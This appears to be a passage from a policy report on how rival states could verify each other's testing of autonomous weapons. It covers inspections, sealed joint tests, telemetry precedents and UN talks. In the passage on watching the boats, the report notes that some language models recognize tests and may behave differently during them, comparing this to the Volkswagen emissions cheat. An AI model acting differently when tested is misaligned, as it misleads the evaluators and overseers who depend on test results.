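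The model fits less well in other respects. In it, enough cooperation guarantees that cheating will be detected. Complete access to a test program would show what the testers did, but nobody could be certain that the testing was enough for a war that hasn't happened.

The motives differ as well. A state that secretly builds missiles gains at its rival's expense, while one that skips tests puts its own troops at risk, so $G$ should be smaller. But secret missiles cost money and skipping tests saves it, so the cost $k$ becomes a benefit. If $G$ falls from 12 to 1 and cheating saves 0.5 instead of costing 0.5, monitoring still has to detect about 58% of attempts. The drop in $G$ barely helps because the state now saves money by cheating.

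Test results also go out of date faster than missile counts. If engineers have retrained a model five times since a test, publishing the old results may give little away, but the results will also reassure a rival less. The owner still can't be sure that publishing them is harmless, because a weakness that comes from the camera, or from a region missing from all the training data, can survive every retraining.

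## What states could verify about each other's testing

A state that learns too little from a rival's rulebooks and from satellites can ask the rival for proof. *Inter-state verification* means one state checking another's claims, and it is separate from the engineering checks in V&V. How much a state can verify depends on the claim. A government that says "we test our weapons" may mean only that it has a rule about testing, or it may mean that a particular weapon will not fire in a storm.

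Suppose Country A has a fleet of uncrewed patrol boats that can attack warships without human approval. Country B worries that they will mistake its fishing boats for warships. A doesn't want such an accident either, so it is willing to offer some evidence.

| A's claim | Evidence that would help | Access B needs | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| We have a rule that requires testing | The published rule | None | Whether officials follow it or quietly waive it |
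| We followed the rule | Dated plans, test logs, refusals and waivers | Test offices, their files and their staff | Whether the records are genuine and complete |
| This type of boat passed | Results of a test that B watched or helped design | The boat or its software, during the test | Whether the test was hard enough |
| The boats at sea run the software that passed | A comparison of software on boats that B picks | Boats in service, again and again | Whether A changes the software after the check |
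| The boats will behave in war as they did in the test | Varied tests and records of real encounters | No amount of access is enough | What the war will be like |

B can confirm that a rule exists by reading it. Inspectors could confirm that the boats at sea run the approved software by comparing digital fingerprints of the code, a method that CSET's *AI Verification* describes. But A could update the boats after the inspectors leave, as Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They suggest devices that alert inspectors to any change, though an innocent update just before a conflict might then look like a violation.

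No inspector can confirm how the boats will behave in a war. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) conclude that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

The doubts also multiply. Suppose B is 90% sure that the boats passed a good test. If they did, B is 80% sure that the boats at sea run the same software, and if that is also true, 60% sure that the results will hold in a war. B's confidence in the whole chain is

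$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \approx 43\%.$$

Perfect proof that the boats passed would raise the total only to 48%. Raising the 60% to 80% would bring it to 58%, but A can do least about that doubt.

### Declarations and shared standards

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that states could manage some of the risks of military AI with confidence-building measures, which are information-sharing arrangements that states began using in the Cold War to prevent misunderstandings. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied the idea to testing in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They feared a "race to the bottom", in which each side cuts its testing short because it expects the other to do the same. They proposed that leaders publicly stress the importance of testing, that militaries publish explanations of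 their test processes, that states agree on common test standards, and that civilian scientists from different countries collaborate on AI safety.

A public commitment is easy to make, so it is weak evidence by itself. Horowitz and Scharre thought it would count for more alongside major investment in test institutions, which outsiders can partly see in budgets. By that standard, the United States weakened its signal when it cut DOT&E's staff. Specific commitments are also stronger evidence than vague ones. Almost any testing could satisfy a promise to test "rigorously," but if A announces that it tests every new software version against fishing boats in fog, a leak or an accident could show that this was false.

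Horowitz and Scharre used American legal reviews as their model for publishing test processes. The United States encourages other countries to review their weapons strictly but keeps its own reviews of particular weapons secret.

They conceded that nobody could enforce or verify common test standards. Standards could still make other evidence easier to interpret. For example, if A and B both define fog as visibility below one kilometer, and both count a weapon's lock-on as a wrongful attack even if it doesn't fire, B can tell what A's results mean.

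The main risk of all these measures is that they might help a rival test better and so field more reliable weapons. A government has to decide whether it fears those more than unreliable ones, and the answer depends on what it shares. Teaching B to test whether software recognizes fishing boats will make A's own fishermen safer, but teaching it to test for decoys will make B's boats harder to beat. The two skills overlap, but a government could still share test cases involving civilians and keep the rest secret.

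### Inspecting the test process

State B could check whether state A follows its own testing rules without seeing any test scores. Suppose A's rules required 200 tests last year. A gives B a numbered list of them, and B picks 10 at random. For each one, A has to produce the dated plan and the logs, with the results blacked out, and make available the people who ran the test. If A skipped 40 of the 200 tests, B has about a 90% chance of picking at least one that was skipped. A would need to take some care in forging the records, because B can compare the dates with satellite pictures of A's test range.

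The list may be incomplete, since even the Pentagon has no complete list of its own AI projects. This kind of inspection also would not show whether the tests included fishing boats in fog.

States may also hesitate to use a right to inspect. The treaty that bans chemical weapons lets members demand "challenge inspections" of one another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. A state that demands one is in effect accusing another of cheating, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. Random checks every year would avoid this problem because nobody would have to make an accusation.

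### Watching the boats

A could instead invite B's officers to watch a patrol boat meet some fishing boats. If A chooses the boat, the weather and the script, the officers will learn that the boat can behave well under those conditions. They would learn more by choosing the boat themselves, because if A had specially prepared one boat out of 20, they would have only a 5% chance of picking it.

Choosing boats at random for testing doesn't help if they all have software that makes them behave differently during tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, so any of these cars would have passed, however it was chosen. A patrol boat could have a hidden test mode too. A model that recognizes tests, as some language models do, might also behave differently during them even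 if nobody designed it to.

Researchers exposed the Volkswagen problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and B could likewise watch A's boats on ordinary patrols. Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents at sea. States would agree on how autonomous vessels should behave near other ships, which might include keeping a minimum distance or giving a clear warning before using force. One attraction of such an agreement is that B could check A's compliance by watching the boats, without inspecting any code.

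Such an agreement would address B's worry about accidents in peacetime, so it would be more useful than most of the other proposals. B would learn less about how the boats would behave in a war, when A might load different software or change their orders. The agreement also wouldn't guarantee good behavior. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents continued.

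### A sealed test

A and B could also run a test together in a way that protects both sides' secrets. It might work like this:

1. A seals a copy of its software by giving B the software's digital fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered the code.
2. B assembles 10,000 simulated encounters at sea, in a mix of conditions that both sides have agreed on, and seals them in the same way.
3. Each side secretly picks a number. They reveal the numbers together and use the sum to draw 300 encounters at random.
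4. A computer that both sides have inspected, with no outside connection, runs the software on those 300.
5. The computer reports only whether the software passed.

A can't train its software on the encounters because it hasn't seen them, and B can't swap in harder ones after seeing the software. B also doesn't find out which encounters caused mistakes.

Suppose A's software always mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat when its nets are hanging from a tall crane, and such boats appear in 0.5% of the encounters. The chance that 300 random draws include at least one is

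$$1-(1-0.005)^{300}\approx 78\%.$$

With about 600 draws, the chance would be 95%. If the 10,000 encounters include no boats with cranes, the chance is zero, however many draws the two sides make.

The test's chance of catching this fault also depends on how many wrongful attacks the two countries agree to tolerate. The chance is 78% if a single one means failure, but only about 19% if two are allowed, because the software then has to meet at least three boats with cranes before it fails.

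A sealed test suits fishing boats because B knows its own fishing fleet better than A does. B can include every kind of boat in the fleet without giving away much, since anyone in the harbor can photograph them. Testing whether A's boats can recognize B's decoys would be far less practical, because B would have to put its decoys in the test. Both countries may also fail to think of conditions that appear only in war, such as fishing boats sailing at night without lights because their crews fear attack.

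B might also try to learn A's weaknesses by running many tests. If the software passes in clear weather and fails in fog, B learns that fog may be a weakness. The two sides would have to limit the number of tests as well as agree on the mix of conditions.

If the two states can't agree on a computer that both trust, they may eventually be able to use cryptography instead. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let A show that its sealed software gave certain answers without revealing the software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a method that took 803 seconds to prove one answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 300 answers would take about 67 hours on one chip, which is manageable. But a patrol boat might make hundreds of decisions in each encounter, and each decision would need its own proof. A smaller model would need less time per proof.

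Even a perfect sealed test would show only that one copy of the software passed. B would still have to find out whether A's boats were running the same software.

### The precedent of missile telemetry

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data from missile tests under START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. *Telemetry* is the measurements, such as acceleration, that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The treaty required each side to broadcast nearly all of its telemetry without encryption and to hand over recordings afterward. Analysts used the data to check treaty limits, including limits on how much weight the missiles could carry. New START, signed in 2010, reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year and let the side conducting the tests choose which ones. That treaty expired in February 2026.

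Telemetry is a useful comparison because it shows that rivals will sometimes give each other raw test data if they get the same in return. The receiving side could also check the recordings against observations from its own radars and ships.

A and B could do something similar after their vessels met at sea. A would hand over the patrol boat's log for those ten minutes, showing how the software classified the fishing boat and why it turned away. B could compare the times and positions with its own recordings. A would reveal something about the range of its sensors, but only for an encounter that B had already watched.

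The comparison with missile tests is much weaker for tests on land. A long-range missile test is hard to hide, so each side knew when the other had to share data. But State A could test its software 10,000 times in an office and hand over only the best results.

Telemetry also measured physical properties that change slowly, such as how much weight a missile could lift, which analysts could work out from its acceleration and other data. Fujimoto and Benz make the same point about the neutron detectors that inspectors used to distinguish a permitted Soviet missile, the SS-25, from the banned SS-20. Experts could check such measurements against an objective standard, but no comparable measurement exists for an AI model's future decisions.

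Inspectors could also watch where the missiles were made. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes a 13-year operation in which 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory in the Soviet city of Votkinsk and checked every truck that left. This kind of inspection would miss a software update, which can reach a whole fleet without passing through a factory gate.

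The biggest difference is that B wants to know how the patrol boats would perform in a war, while the treaties limited only how many missiles each side could have and what they could carry. Neither side had to prove that its missiles would work. In the early 1980s, some American critics doubted that missiles tested over the Pacific would be as accurate on a wartime flight over the North Pole, but the two sides could verify START's limits without settling that question.

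Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about AI agreements in general, concluding that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. That conclusion mainly concerns AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can find and count. The vision software for a patrol boat may need far fewer. Baker's advice that states build an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to expand it when the political will exists, still applies. If A and B already exchanged logs once a year, they could ask for more in a crisis without negotiating a new arrangement.

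### What states have agreed so far

States that endorse the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, undertake to test military AI rigorously for its defined uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after fielding, they should also make sure that its critical safety features haven't degraded. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). China and Russia were not among them.

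The declaration isn't legally binding, doesn't provide for inspections, and doesn't require states that endorse it to publish test results. An endorsement is at most evidence that a government accepts a rule about testing.

Talks in Geneva under a UN weapons convention have gone into more detail. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, recommends testing that includes realistic simulations, so that commanders and operators understand what a weapon can and can't do. It also recommends a new legal review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon chooses or attacks targets. The draft doesn't provide for inspections, but states may voluntarily exchange their legal-review practices, subject to national security and trade secrets.

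The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to a UN transcript, Turkey's delegate said for the record before the adoption that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. On that reading, even a sealed test, which is designed to keep both secret, would have to be voluntary.

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do, and the chair explained that the purpose for which a state designed it doesn't matter. Under Directive 3000.09, adding a button for an operator to approve each attack can exempt a munition from senior review. Under the Geneva definition, the same munition would still count as a lethal autonomous weapon if its software could attack without an operator. A rival using this definition wouldn't have to guess how the owner intends to use a weapon, but would still need to know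 what the software can do.

The definition also covers weapons and components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the weapon that attacks it may change from moment to moment. A state that claimed such a system had passed a test would have to specify which combinations it had tested.

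On November 21, 2026, governments agreed to work toward an international agreement on these weapons. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states had favored a binding treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition prevented a mandate to negotiate one. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draw up the rules. If they keep the December 2025 wording, states will share a recommendation to test their weapons but have no way to check whether others have done so.

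The United States and China are also talking directly about AI, but none of the reported outcomes concerns testing. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents met again in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

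A channel for incidents could still help if a weapon like A's patrol boats fired on a fishing boat. Fujimoto and Benz warn that a government may be unable to explain such a failure convincingly or to promise that it won't happen again. If the two sides were already exchanging logs from ordinary encounters, the government would at least have some evidence that the attack was an accident.
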